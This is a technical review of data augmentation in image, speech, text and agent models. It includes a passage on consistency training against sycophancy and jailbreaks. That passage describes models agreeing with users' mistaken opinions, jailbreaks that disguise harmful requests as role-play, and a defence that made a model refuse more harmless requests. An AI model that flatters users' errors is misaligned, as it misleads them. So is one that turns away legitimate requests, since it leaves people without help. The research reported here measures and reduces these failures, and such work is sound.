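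Most of the published results come from a model trained with augmentation, though the work is often described as a case of data replacing augmentation. According to a footnote, after the first release the group trained an improved large model for many more passes and added SpecAugment and two other forms of regularisation. On LibriSpeech's clean test set, this second model had the same error rate (2.7%) as a model trained on LibriSpeech. On 13 other test sets, it averaged 12.8%, compared with 29.3% for the LibriSpeech model.

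The variety of the data probably explains most of that difference. The smallest Whisper model, with 39 million parameters and no augmentation, did much worse than the best LibriSpeech-trained model on LibriSpeech's clean set, with a word error rate of 6.7%, but roughly matched it on the other test sets. A later survey, *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), also credits the scale and diversity of Whisper's training data for its robustness to noise and accents.

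### Why text is harder to perturb

Blanking out a fifth of a photograph of a cup usually leaves the cup recognizable, but deleting one of the five words in "The cup is not broken" can reverse its meaning. Text also has no equivalent of a slight blur or stretch, since no word lies a tenth of the way from "cup" to "bowl". A program can add noise to the lists of numbers that represent words inside a network, but the result no longer corresponds to any sentence, so a person can't read it to check that the label is still right.

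Before large language models, researchers mostly augmented text for narrow tasks, such as deciding whether a film review was favourable. Some methods replaced words with synonyms, swapped neighbouring words or deleted a few at random. Back-translation was less disruptive. It translated a sentence into another language and back, which usually produced a paraphrase with the same meaning.

Language models can now write the paraphrases themselves. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) notes that rewriting training texts in several versions has produced good gains, but that experts must design the whole process and nobody can guarantee that the model improves evenly.

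### Prompts that change the answer

A language model may answer a question correctly and then get it wrong when somebody rephrases it. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to look up places and do calculations with software tools. They then tested it on requests that were reworded to be colloquial or vague, or had irrelevant detail added. Accuracy fell, whether the model had learned by imitating examples or by trial and error. Some of the vague requests left out names, which would make them harder for a person too. Simple format changes, such as renaming the "arguments" field of a tool call to "args" or returning results as a table, made little difference.

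Models also tend to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, a habit known as sycophancy. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, treated this as a missing invariance. The model should respond to a question in the same way whether or not the user adds an opinion. Their main method, which Chua and colleagues had introduced earlier, has three steps:

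1. Give the model a plain prompt, such as a multiple-choice question, and record its response.
2. Add a misleading cue to the prompt, such as a remark that the user prefers one of the wrong options.
3. Train the model to give the recorded response to the altered prompt.

AugMix's consistency loss applies a similar idea to images. The language model's own earlier response serves as the label, so nobody has to write the correct answers. The researchers trained the model on one set of questions and tested it on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. They measured how often it avoided a wrong answer that the user had suggested and how accurately it answered the unaltered exam.

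| Model | Avoids the suggested answer, before → after | Accuracy on the plain exam, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% → 61.7% | 61.0% → 61.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% → 80.0% | 76.9% → 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% → 74.0% | 65.9% → 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% → 79.5% | 81.4% → 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% → 89.2% | 90.3% → 89.1% |

The four smaller models improved by about 10 to 13 points with no loss of accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was already much less sycophantic, improved by three points and lost about one point on the exam. The test used new questions but the same kind of cue as in training, so the table doesn't show whether the models would also resist subtler pressure.

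The source of the recorded responses can greatly affect the results. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on responses from the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo, its exam accuracy fell to 66.4% and it became more sycophantic.

They also tried training the network's internal signals to match. If $h_{t,l}(p)$ is the list of numbers that the network computes at position $t$ and layer $l$ for a prompt $p$, this version minimises the average of

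$$\big\|h_{t,l}(p_{\text{altered}}) - h^{\text{original}}_{t,l}(p_{\text{plain}})\big\|^2$$

over all layers and over the stretch of text at the end that both prompts share. The second term comes from the model as it was before training. This reduced sycophancy about as much as training on responses did.

The same approach had larger drawbacks when the group used it against jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, for example as role-play, to get around a model's refusal. Training on responses cut the success rate of jailbreaks against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9% on one test and from 47.2% to 8.4% on another. But the model also refused more harmless requests that looked dangerous. The share it answered fell from 89.5% to 77.9% on one set and from 98.1% to 73.1% on another. Each set has only about 100 requests, and ordinary users rarely ask such things. Matching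 the internal signals caused fewer needless refusals overall but stopped far fewer jailbreaks.

Consistency training can't correct a bad response to the plain prompt, and will spread it to the altered ones. For their jailbreak experiments, Irpan and colleagues therefore kept only requests that the model had refused in their plain form. Someone also has to decide which additions to a prompt are irrelevant. For example, a model should give the same answer to a chemistry question whether or not the user guesses at it, but it should change a recipe if the user mentions an allergy. The group warns that a model trained this way might learn to ignore too much.

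### Random masking and repeated text

Language models usually train on most of their text only once or a few times, so they have needed less protection from overfitting than image classifiers. That could change if computing power keeps growing faster than the supply of text. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares diffusion and autoregressive models trained on small amounts of text repeated many times.

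The usual kind of language model predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. A masked diffusion model learns to fill in blanks. Each time it trains on a text, the program hides a random share of the tokens, between 0 and 100%, and trains the model to predict them from the rest. To write, the model starts with all blanks and fills them in over several rounds.

Trained on 100 million unique tokens, the best left-to-right model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 passes through the data and then began to overfit. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 passes and showed no sign of overfitting. Repeated text was estimated to be almost as useful as new text for about 4 passes in left-to-right models and about 100 in diffusion models. However, the diffusion models needed far more computation and were much worse after a single pass.

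Prabhudesai and colleagues propose that the random masking acts as augmentation. A text of 10 tokens gives a left-to-right model the same 10 prediction problems every time, but there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ways to mask it. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* makes this counting argument but acknowledges that many of the masked versions hardly differ. To test the idea, Prabhudesai's group trained ordinary models to predict the tokens in several random orders as well as from left to right. Models trained on more orders overfit less, and with 16 orders the loss came close to that of the diffusion model. Hiding some of the input tokens while keeping the left-to-right order did not help.

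Another group soon found that it did. Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, trained models with 0.6 billion parameters on 3 billion tokens for 120 passes. They then averaged each model's accuracy on six tests:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Left to right | 46.8% |
| Left to right, with randomly masked input | 47.9% |
| Masked diffusion | 48.1% |
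| Left to right, with stronger weight decay | 49.9% |
| Left to right, with dropout | 51.3% |

Weight decay shrinks all of a network's parameters slightly at every step. Masking the input gave a left-to-right model nearly all of the diffusion model's advantage, and the two older forms of regularisation did better than either. The two groups used different models and masked the input in different ways, which may explain why they disagree about masking. But Gao and colleagues' results raise a more serious doubt about the original comparison, because its left-to-right models may have had too little regularisation.

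A test from June 2026 supports that doubt. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained both kinds of model, with 257 million parameters each, on 100 million different tokens. These are their losses:

| Model | Usual weight decay | Strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Masked diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

With the usual setting, the diffusion model has a clear lead. With strong weight decay, the two are about equal. (The diffusion figure is an upper limit on the true loss, so 3.48 isn't necessarily worse than 3.42.)

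Masking still added something. The group trained left-to-right models on each text twice per step, once intact and once with random tokens masked, and added the two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}}(x) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}}(\tilde{x})$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the masked copy, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The tokens to predict stay the same, so this is augmentation in the ordinary sense. Adding masking to strong weight decay lowered the loss at all five model sizes and in every repetition. The gain grew from 0.006 for the smallest model to 0.03 for the largest, which had 1.4 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues estimate that masking helps about as much as training on 1.3 times as much text. Masking takes more computation per step, but they had already chosen the best number of passes for the models without it, so more passes would not have given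 those models the same gain. The experiments used at most 400 million different tokens, a tiny amount for a language model, and the benefit at normal scale is unknown.

### Agents in unfamiliar environments

Language models increasingly work as agents that use software tools over many steps. Training them in one fixed environment can make them rely on that environment's details. Lv and colleagues trained their model on successful examples of tool use and then changed the tools or their replies. They also tried adding three kinds of altered examples to the training data: examples with unexpected replies that the agent had to act on, examples with fatal errors after which it had to give up, and examples with reworded tool names and descriptions.

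The first three columns of figures show the change in accuracy from unaltered tasks, in percentage points. The last column shows how often the agent correctly refused to answer.

| Training | Description forbids using a familiar tool | Reply redirects the agent to another tool | Tools work in reverse order | Refuses after a fatal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −29.8 | −8.5 | −8.5 | 12.2% |
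| Ordinary examples | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2% |
| + unexpected replies | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7% |
| + fatal errors | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2% |
| + reworded tools | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1% |
| + all three | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6% |

Ordinary training made the agent much more fragile, and training on altered examples reversed most of that effect. As with image corruptions, each perturbation helped mainly against similar changes. The group kept the specific test variations out of training, but the agent had still practised on other examples of redirected tools and fatal errors. The clearest transfer came from rewording the tools, which also helped when the tools worked in reverse order. All these tests used the same simulated environment.

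In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with 8 billion parameters by trial and error in one environment and tested it in entirely different ones. The environments were an online shop, a box-pushing puzzle, a simulated household and a simulated science laboratory. In half of the training attempts, they added irrelevant facts to what the agent read, such as the colour of a wall.

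Across the 15 combinations of starting model, training environment and test environment, the agent's average success rate was 23.2% before this training. It fell to 16.4% after ordinary training and to 19.2% after training with the irrelevant facts, so adding the facts prevented about two fifths of the decline. Training with the facts gave better results than ordinary training in 11 of the 15 combinations, but in 14 of the 15 the agent still did worse than before training. The added facts kept the agent from forgetting some of its general skills, but there is little sign that they helped it learn new ones.

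Agents trained on the abstract box-pushing puzzle kept more of their ability in other environments than agents trained in the more realistic household. Liu and colleagues think this is because the puzzle requires more planning and gives the agent more information to sort through.

In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the whole environment, as domain randomization does for robots. They generated 1,000 small software environments covering everyday situations, each with its own tools and database, and trained agents only in these. They report strong results on three benchmarks whose environments were not used in training.

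## When does augmentation do harm?

Augmentation can lower accuracy on ordinary images, either for a few classes or for a whole test set, and average scores often don't show the drop. Sometimes the perturbation doesn't suit the task. Very small crops are too strong for short training, training with noise can make a network less accurate on foggy or low-contrast images, and random crops make it rely more on texture. Augmentation can also do harm even when every label is correct.

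### Perturbations that damage the label

Mirroring turns a "b" into a "d", and rotating a 6 by 180 degrees turns it into a 9, so the original label becomes wrong. *Perception Encoder* found that mirroring is less of a problem for whole words. This is probably because a mirrored word rarely looks like another word.

In a chest X-ray, the heart normally lies towards the patient's left. A mirrored copy looks like dextrocardia, a rare condition in which the heart lies towards the right, so the label "normal" becomes wrong. If the label gives the side a tumour is on, the augmentation program can swap left and right in the label, but the heart will still be on the wrong side.

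A random colour change can turn a ripe tomato green while leaving its label as "ripe". Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023) found in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* that colour changes on ImageNet often made networks confuse classes that differ in colour or texture. On tissue slides, colour changes did almost no damage, because much of the variation in shade came from the laboratory rather than the disease.

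The same perturbation can preserve the label for one class and destroy it for another. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, tested six trained ImageNet networks on cropped pictures. On average, accuracy held up until the crop covered less than about 30% of the picture. For some classes a crop covering 8% was enough, while for others accuracy started to fall at about 50%. Sensitivity to cutout and colour changes also varied by class, and the same classes were sensitive across the six networks.

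Laser speckle shows how much the effect of augmentation depends on the kind of image. When laser light hits a rough surface, the reflected waves interfere and form a grainy pattern that depends on the material. In *Structural Preservation Governs Data Augmentation in Deep Learning-Based Laser Speckle Material Classification*, Salem and Diab (2026) trained 120 networks to recognise 30 materials from 39,609 speckle images, using 20 augmentation settings on two kinds of network, with three runs of each combination. They scored the networks by macro F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each class and averages over the classes. A perfect score is 1.

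Both kinds of network scored below 0.11 with blur at any of three strengths. With independent noise on each pixel, the better one, EfficientNet-B0, scored about 0.23 or less. Correlated noise, which is similar in neighbouring pixels, gave much higher scores, and its medium setting was among the best for EfficientNet-B0. In a regression over all the settings, blur and independent noise had significant negative effects on both kinds of network, and correlated noise had a significant positive effect.

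Blurring a photograph of a cup removes its grain but leaves its outline. A speckle pattern has no outline, so the network can use only the grain. Salem and Diab conclude that preserving the pattern's structure matters more than the size of the perturbation. Their evidence that blur and independent noise do harm is stronger than their evidence that correlated noise helps, because plain random crops were also among the best settings. If the program blurred every training image, part of the collapse may have happened because the network never trained on a sharp one. The test images also came from the same physical samples as the training images, so the scores don't measure how well the networks would handle new samples.

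### Losses that the average hides

Balestriero and colleagues also trained 20 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet at each of several strengths of random cropping. As the smallest allowed crop shrank from the whole picture to 8% of it, average accuracy rose, but accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46%, and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%. When they reused the networks for iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs with 10,000 classes, stronger cropping also lowered accuracy on one class from 70% to 30%.

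These are extreme cases. In a statistical test at 95% confidence, Balestriero and colleagues found evidence that cropping did not help 4.5% of ImageNet classes in ResNet-50, and only 0.1% in ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer network. For weight decay, which involves no assumptions about images, the figures were 30.3% and 78.8%. Uneven effects across classes are therefore a problem with regularisation in general, not just augmentation.

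When Balestriero and colleagues stopped cropping the classes that cropping harms, accuracy on those classes still fell about as fast as before. Kirichenko and colleagues explain that the harm can come from cropping other classes. A crop of a car may show only a wheel but keep the label "car", so the network learns to call wheels "car" and becomes less accurate on wheels. Leaving the wheel pictures uncropped may even make this worse, since most close-ups of wheels would then have the label "car".

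Much of the reported loss also came from ImageNet's labels, which allow only one right answer per picture even though some classes overlap, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". Kirichenko and colleagues rescored the networks with newer labels that accept every reasonable answer. For the 50 classes that had lost most under the original labels, the average loss shrank from 5 points to 1. On barn spiders, the strongest crops now gave the best result. But 37 classes still lost more than 4 points, compared with 83 under the original labels.

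The group also sorted the confusions behind the largest losses, leaving out animals because their labels are less reliable:

- about 53% were between similar things, such as a frying pan and a wok;
- 21% were between things that often appear together, such as an academic gown and a mortarboard;
- 16% were between classes with nearly the same meaning;
- 10% were between unrelated things, such as a bath towel and a pillow.

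Their remedy changes the crop strength for classes that the network assigns too often. For each class, they counted false positives (other pictures that the network put in the class) and false negatives (pictures of the class that it missed). They picked the 50 classes whose false positives had grown most under strong crops, and gave each the crop strength that produced the fewest mistakes of both kinds.

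| Crops | All classes | The 50 harmed classes | The other 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 8% of the picture | 76.79% | 53.93% | 77.99% |
| At least 60% of the picture | 74.65% | 59.11% | 75.47% |
| No random crops for the harmed classes | 76.11% | 43.02% | 77.85% |
| Adjusted for the 50 classes with the most new false positives | 76.68% | 56.34% | 77.75% |

The adjustment recovered nearly half of the difference between strong and mild crops on the harmed classes, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. The group chose the settings using the same images it used to report the results, so the reported gain is probably slightly too high.

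### Objects that look larger in training

Random resized crops usually enlarge the objects in training images. For testing, the program typically resizes the image so that its shorter side is 256 pixels, then cuts out the central 224 by 224 pixels. In *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019) calculated the resulting difference in apparent object size between training and testing.

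Take a square picture, 256 pixels on each side, of a cup 50 pixels wide. In the test image, the cup is still 50 pixels wide. A training crop that covers half the area is 181 pixels on each side, and enlarging it to 224 makes the cup 62 pixels wide. If a crop covers only 8% of the area, the cup becomes 155 pixels wide. For a crop that covers a share $s$ of a square picture,

$$\frac{\text{size in the test image}}{\text{size in the training image}} = \sqrt{s} \times \frac{256}{224}$$

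With $s$ spread evenly between 8% and 100%, $\sqrt{s}$ averages 0.71, so the ratio averages about 0.8. The ratio can be as low as a third.

The remedy is to enlarge the test images by a factor of 1/0.8, from 224 to about 280 pixels. Touvron and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 that they had trained at 224 pixels:

| Size of the test image | 128 | 224 | 256 | 288 | 320 | 384 | 448 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
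| Accuracy | 65.4% | 77.0% | 78.0% | 78.4% | 78.3% | 77.7% | 76.6% |

The best size is close to the predicted 280. Larger images cause a different mismatch, because the network averages its internal signals over more positions than it did in training. Retraining only the last layers to correct for this raised accuracy to 79.0% at 384 pixels.

Larger test images also contain more detail, which might explain some of the gain. But a network trained on 128-pixel images, with its last layers retrained, scored 77.1% on 224-pixel test images, about the same as a network trained throughout on more detailed 224-pixel images.

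The correction has since come into wider use. A 2020 follow-up with the same main title, *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, applied it to EfficientNet and checked the results on ImageNetV2. Kirichenko and colleagues trained at 176 pixels and tested at 224 for the same reason.

### Correct labels, higher error

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, proved that augmentation can raise the error on ordinary data even when every perturbed example has the right label. They studied linear models with more weights than training examples. Many sets of weights can fit the training data perfectly in such models, and they assumed that training finds the set with the smallest sum of squares.

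In a numerical version of their smallest example, the true rule is $y = 2x_1 + 0x_2 + x_3$, and the only training example is $x = (0, 0, 1)$, with $y = 1$.

1. Without augmentation, the data determine only the third weight. The smallest weights that fit are $(0, 0, 1)$.
2. Add a perturbed copy, $(1, 1, 1)$, with its correct label, 3. Now the first two weights must add up to 2. The smallest solution divides this equally, which gives $(1, 1, 1)$.
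3. Compare both solutions with the true weights, $(2, 0, 1)$. Augmentation has reduced the error in the first weight from 2 to 1, but raised the error in the second from 0 to 1.
4. On new data, an error in a weight matters more if its input varies more. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated with mean 0, and that $x_1$ has variance 1 and $x_2$ has variance 10. The average squared error is $1 \times 2^2 + 10 \times 0^2 = 4$ without augmentation and $1 \times 1^2 + 10 \times 1^2 = 11$ with it.

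The copy reveals only the sum of the two weights, and the preference for small weights then divides that sum wrongly. If $x_2$ had a variance below 3, augmentation would have helped. For true weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ with a positive sum, and variances $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, augmentation does harm when

$$\lambda_2(\theta_1 - 3\theta_2) > \lambda_1(3\theta_1 - \theta_2)$$

Augmentation is safe in this setting if the inputs are uncorrelated and vary equally, or if there are enough different copies to determine every weight. A single copy that changed only $x_1$ would also be safe, because it would determine the first weight exactly.

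Unlabelled data can remove the effect because they show how much each input varies. The method, called robust self-training, has two steps:

1. Train an ordinary model on the labelled data and use it to predict labels for many unlabelled inputs.
2. Train a second model that fits the labelled examples and their perturbed copies, and otherwise stays as close as possible to the first model's predictions on the unlabelled inputs.

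In the example, the second model's first two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, must still add up to 2. Both weights were zero in the first model, so the average squared difference between the two models' predictions is $w_1^2 + 10w_2^2$. This is smallest at $w_1 \approx 1.82$ and $w_2 \approx 0.18$, and the error on new data falls to about 0.36. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, for linear models with noise-free labels and unlimited unlabelled data, this method never gives a higher error than ordinary training.

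Neural networks follow this theory only in part. On CIFAR-10, adding 500,000 unlabelled images to adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 45.8% to 58.5%. It also raised clean accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8%, still below the 95.2% of ordinary training. The loss of clean accuracy also shrinks as the labelled training set grows, both on CIFAR-10 and in the simulations of *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019). Random rotations and shifts did not reduce clean accuracy, which was 95.1% with them and 94.6% without, so ordinary augmentation can avoid the problem the theorem describes.

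### Less reliable confidence

A classifier gives a probability with each answer, and people may use it to decide which answers to check. The network is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. To measure this, a program sorts $n$ predictions into groups $B_m$ with similar confidence and calculates the expected calibration error,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\big|$$

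Suppose a network makes 100 predictions. It makes 60 with 90% confidence and gets 57 right (95%), and it makes 40 with 60% confidence and gets 28 right (70%). The network is under-confident, because its accuracy exceeds its confidence by 5 points in the first group and 10 in the second. Its calibration error is the weighted average of these gaps, $0.6 \times 5 + 0.4 \times 10 = 7$ points.

Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration*, found that mixup can make an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks, underconfident. A single network tends to be overconfident, and mixup's blended labels reduce its confidence. Averaging reduces confidence further because the networks disagree about difficult images.

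The table shows ensembles of four networks that share most of their parameters, all trained with AugMix:

| Added to AugMix | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 calibration error | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.36% | 1.02% | 83.57% | 2.96% |
| mixup | 97.52% | 1.71% | 83.77% | 4.19% |
| mixup for some classes | 97.47% | 0.45% | 83.74% | 2.35% |

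The last row shows the group's remedy, which checks every class on held-out images after each pass through the data and uses mixup only for classes where the model's confidence is at least as high as its accuracy. In one ensemble, cats and dogs got mixup in more than 80% of the passes, and cars and ships in fewer than 10%.

Softened labels are the likely cause. Label smoothing, which moves some probability to the other classes without blending images, also worsened calibration in ensembles, while AugMix alone did not make them under-confident. On ImageNet, however, mixup raised an ensemble's calibration error only from 2.0% to 2.1%. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, where networks are usually overconfident, adding mixup lowered the error from 7.1% to 4.8%.

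Strong mixing can make even a single network under-confident. *Balancing Two Classifiers via A Simplex ETF Structure for Model Calibration* (2025) found that confidence falls rapidly as mixup's $\alpha$ increases. *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) measured a calibration error of 14.03% for one network trained with mixup and 7.54% after adding a method that prepares the network for unfavourable changes in the data. Under-confidence could matter for current training recipes, which often mix more strongly than the original ImageNet experiments.

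### Checking for harm

Kirichenko and colleagues recommend training a second network with milder augmentation and comparing false positives and false negatives for each class. If "wheel" has more false negatives under strong crops and "car" has more false positives, an engineer should try milder crops for cars. The comparison needs several networks at each augmentation strength, because ImageNet has 50 validation images per class and a single image changes a class's accuracy by two percentage points.

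An engineer can run some checks without a second network. One is to perturb held-back images increasingly strongly and see which classes become unrecognisable first, as Balestriero and colleagues did. Testing the finished network at several image sizes will reveal a mismatch in object size. Calibration checks should cover the whole ensemble, which can be poorly calibrated even when its members are well calibrated.

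Calibration can also differ between classes. May, Caton and Dondio (2026), in *Impact of Data Augmentation on Confidence Calibration in Melanoma Classification*, trained single networks to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, and augmented part of the training data. CutMix, mixup, RandAugment and TrivialAugment all lowered the calibration error, from 5.0% to between 1.8% and 2.6% for the smaller of two networks, and from 2.1% to between 1.7% and 2.0% for the larger. This fits the explanation of Wen and colleagues, because there was no ensemble to reduce confidence further. But only about 60 of the roughly 3,300 test images showed melanomas, so a network could be badly overconfident about the cancers it misses and still have a low overall calibration error.

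## Do models trained on web-scale data still need augmentation?

Models trained on hundreds of millions of varied images need much less augmentation than models trained on a million. Augmentation still helps when data are scarce and the network trains on the same examples many times, or when data are plentiful but lack some variation that will appear in use, such as severe noise.

### Variety instead of perturbation

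People upload blurred, grainy, badly lit and heavily compressed pictures to the web, so a model trained on them gets real examples of much of the damage that augmentation imitates. It also gets views that perturbing a picture cannot supply, such as the back of a cup when the original shows only the front.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the best-known example of a model that was robust without much augmentation. It learned to match web images with their captions, using little augmentation beyond random crops. It was far more robust to natural shift than models trained on ImageNet, for which special augmentation had given almost no effective robustness on newly collected photographs. Training on varied recordings later made the speech recogniser Whisper more robust too.

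CLIP may score well because it learned features that work on unfamiliar images, or because the test images were already familiar to it. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argued in *LAION-C* that the older tests cannot distinguish between these explanations, and built a new test.

### Why ImageNet-C stopped being a test of the unfamiliar

Training on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, exposes a network to blur, noise and other damage like that in ImageNet-C, whereas training only on clean ImageNet photographs does not. Li and colleagues searched LAION for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and easily found pictures with similar damage. They also compared test sets with LAION using FID, a standard measure of distance between image collections. The distance was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for their own test set.

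The new test, LAION-C, has six distortions, each at five strengths:

- Mosaic divides the picture into a grid and replaces each tile with a different photograph of similar average colour.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture as short, bent vertical strokes.
- Glitch shifts parts of the picture sideways and pulls the colour channels apart.
- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.
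- Geometric shapes covers the picture with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles and stars.
- Stickers covers it with 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs.

The group applied these to ImageNet validation photographs from 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, which produced more than 130,000 test images. They tested 58 image classifiers and two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Nineteen students also sorted the images in a darkened laboratory. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds, had another 2 seconds to choose a class, and earned a bonus for high scores.

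The table gives accuracy averaged over the five strengths; random guessing would score 6.25%. The CLIP model is a large vision transformer that was trained further on ImageNet classes. EVA-G is a very large vision transformer.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | ResNet-50, ImageNet only | GPT-4o | CLIP | EVA-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 28.0% | 42.8% | 52.6% | 48.8% |
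| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 18.8% | 45.4% | 49.8% | 53.6% |
| Glitch | 71.0% | 78.7% | 20.8% | 65.1% | 68.2% | 70.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 23.4% | 80.1% | 98.6% | 97.2% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 21.2% | 54.2% | 55.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 7.0% | 36.5% | 22.4% | 53.4% |
| Average | 47.0% | 55.2% | 19.9% | 54.1% | 57.8% | 67.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or beat the best people on unfamiliar distortions, whereas in 2018 people were far ahead. EVA-G averaged 12 points higher than the best person, but its whole lead comes from the checkerboard, shapes and stickers. The best person did better on the other three distortions. Each person judged only about 300 images per distortion, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

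The models also succeed in a different way from people. At the highest strength, stickers hide about 92% of the object, and some models probably guess the class from the bits of background that remain visible. The CLIP and EVA-G models had a good chance to learn this shortcut because they had trained on other ImageNet photographs with similar backgrounds. People and models also failed on different images. The models' agreement with people about which images are hard reached at most about 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

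### Generalisation or exposure?

Exposure to similar damage in training could explain why web-trained models score well on ImageNet-C, but it does not explain their results on LAION-C well. The web contains photo mosaics and glitch art, so the new distortions may not be completely unfamiliar. But photographs covered with 150 or more random shapes must be very rare, and EVA-G still classified 81% of them correctly, averaged over the five strengths. This is good evidence that large models can now handle some kinds of damage that are very rare in their training data.

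The comparison is weaker evidence that varied data are the reason, because the web-trained models are also larger and newer than the ResNet-50. Perturbation may also have contributed, since EVA models learn partly by filling in hidden patches of pictures. Li and colleagues suggest that this kind of training may explain why models do so well on partly covered objects.

The group also took a CLIP model trained on about two billion LAION images and trained it further on 336,000 ImageNet photographs with the LAION-C distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines, while accuracy on undistorted images fell only from 99.8% to 99.2%. The group ran this experiment to check that the distorted images were still recognisable, not to recommend it as a route to general robustness. Even so, training on a few hundred thousand targeted examples gave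 the model a robustness to these distortions that two billion varied images had not.

### Scarce data

Vision transformers have fewer built-in assumptions about images than convolutional networks, so they depend more on large datasets or augmentation. Steiner and colleagues compared the two in *How to train your ViT?* (2021) and found that, with enough computation, the right combination of augmentation and other regularisation improved accuracy about as much as a tenfold increase in training images. On ImageNet-21k, which is about ten times the size of the usual ImageNet training set, the same combination mostly made results worse unless training also used more computation. Similarly, in the experiments on random crops, strong augmentation helped only when training was long.

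On LAION-C, a medium-sized vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21k with augmentation and regularisation scored 47.1%, while a CLIP model of similar size, trained on far more images from LAION, scored 36.4%. The CLIP model divides each picture into fewer, larger patches, which may explain part of the difference, but a bigger dataset does not guarantee a more robust model.

People now often take a model that someone else has trained on plentiful data and fine-tune it on a small dataset of their own. Steiner and colleagues found that strong augmentation did not help with this fine-tuning, even though the new dataset was small. *Self-supervised Pretraining of Cell Segmentation Models* (2026) reports the same for microscope images. Its pretraining cropped, mirrored and blurred the images and changed their brightness and contrast by up to 40%. Its fine-tuning only inverted some images and changed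 brightness by up to 5%, because stronger changes lowered accuracy on both held-out images and new kinds of data. This is probably because the pretrained model already ignores the usual perturbations, so repeating them makes training harder without adding information. The LAION-C experiment had a different result because its perturbations were new to the model and matched the test.

### Plentiful data

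*You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning* (Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test of whether large datasets can replace augmentation. It used DINOv2, which learns from unlabeled images by giving matching outputs for different crops of the same photograph. Researchers had believed such methods depended on heavy augmentation. Two older methods, SimCLR and BYOL, lost 27.6 and 13.1 points of accuracy respectively when trained on ImageNet with random resized crops alone.

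Moutakanni and colleagues trained DINOv2 in four ways:

1. The original recipe changes the colours of each crop independently, along with blurring, mirroring and other operations.
2. The shared recipe applies the same random changes to every crop of a photograph. The network still gets more varied pictures, but nothing in training requires it to ignore a colour change.
3. The third recipe uses only random resized crops.
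4. The fourth uses crops without random resizing, so objects keep their size and proportions.

All four also hid some patches of the image for the network to fill in. The group trained the network on 142 million images, then froze it and trained a simple classifier or predictor on its outputs. For depth, lower error is better.

| Recipe | ImageNet accuracy | Wildlife accuracy | Score for labelling every pixel | Error in estimating depth |
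|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.4% | 73.6% | 45.6 | 0.413 |
| Shared changes | 84.0% | 73.6% | 44.8 | 0.414 |
| Random resized crops only | 83.5% | 71.1% | 44.4 | 0.415 |
| Crops without resizing | 83.4% | 71.4% | 43.5 | 0.417 |

Removing almost all augmentation lowered scores by one point on ImageNet and about two on wildlife photographs and pixel labelling. The drop was much larger with less data. When the network trained on ImageNet alone, it scored 73.5% with crops without resizing and over 80% with the original recipe. Longer training on ImageNet also made the networks trained without colour changes worse, as overfitting would.

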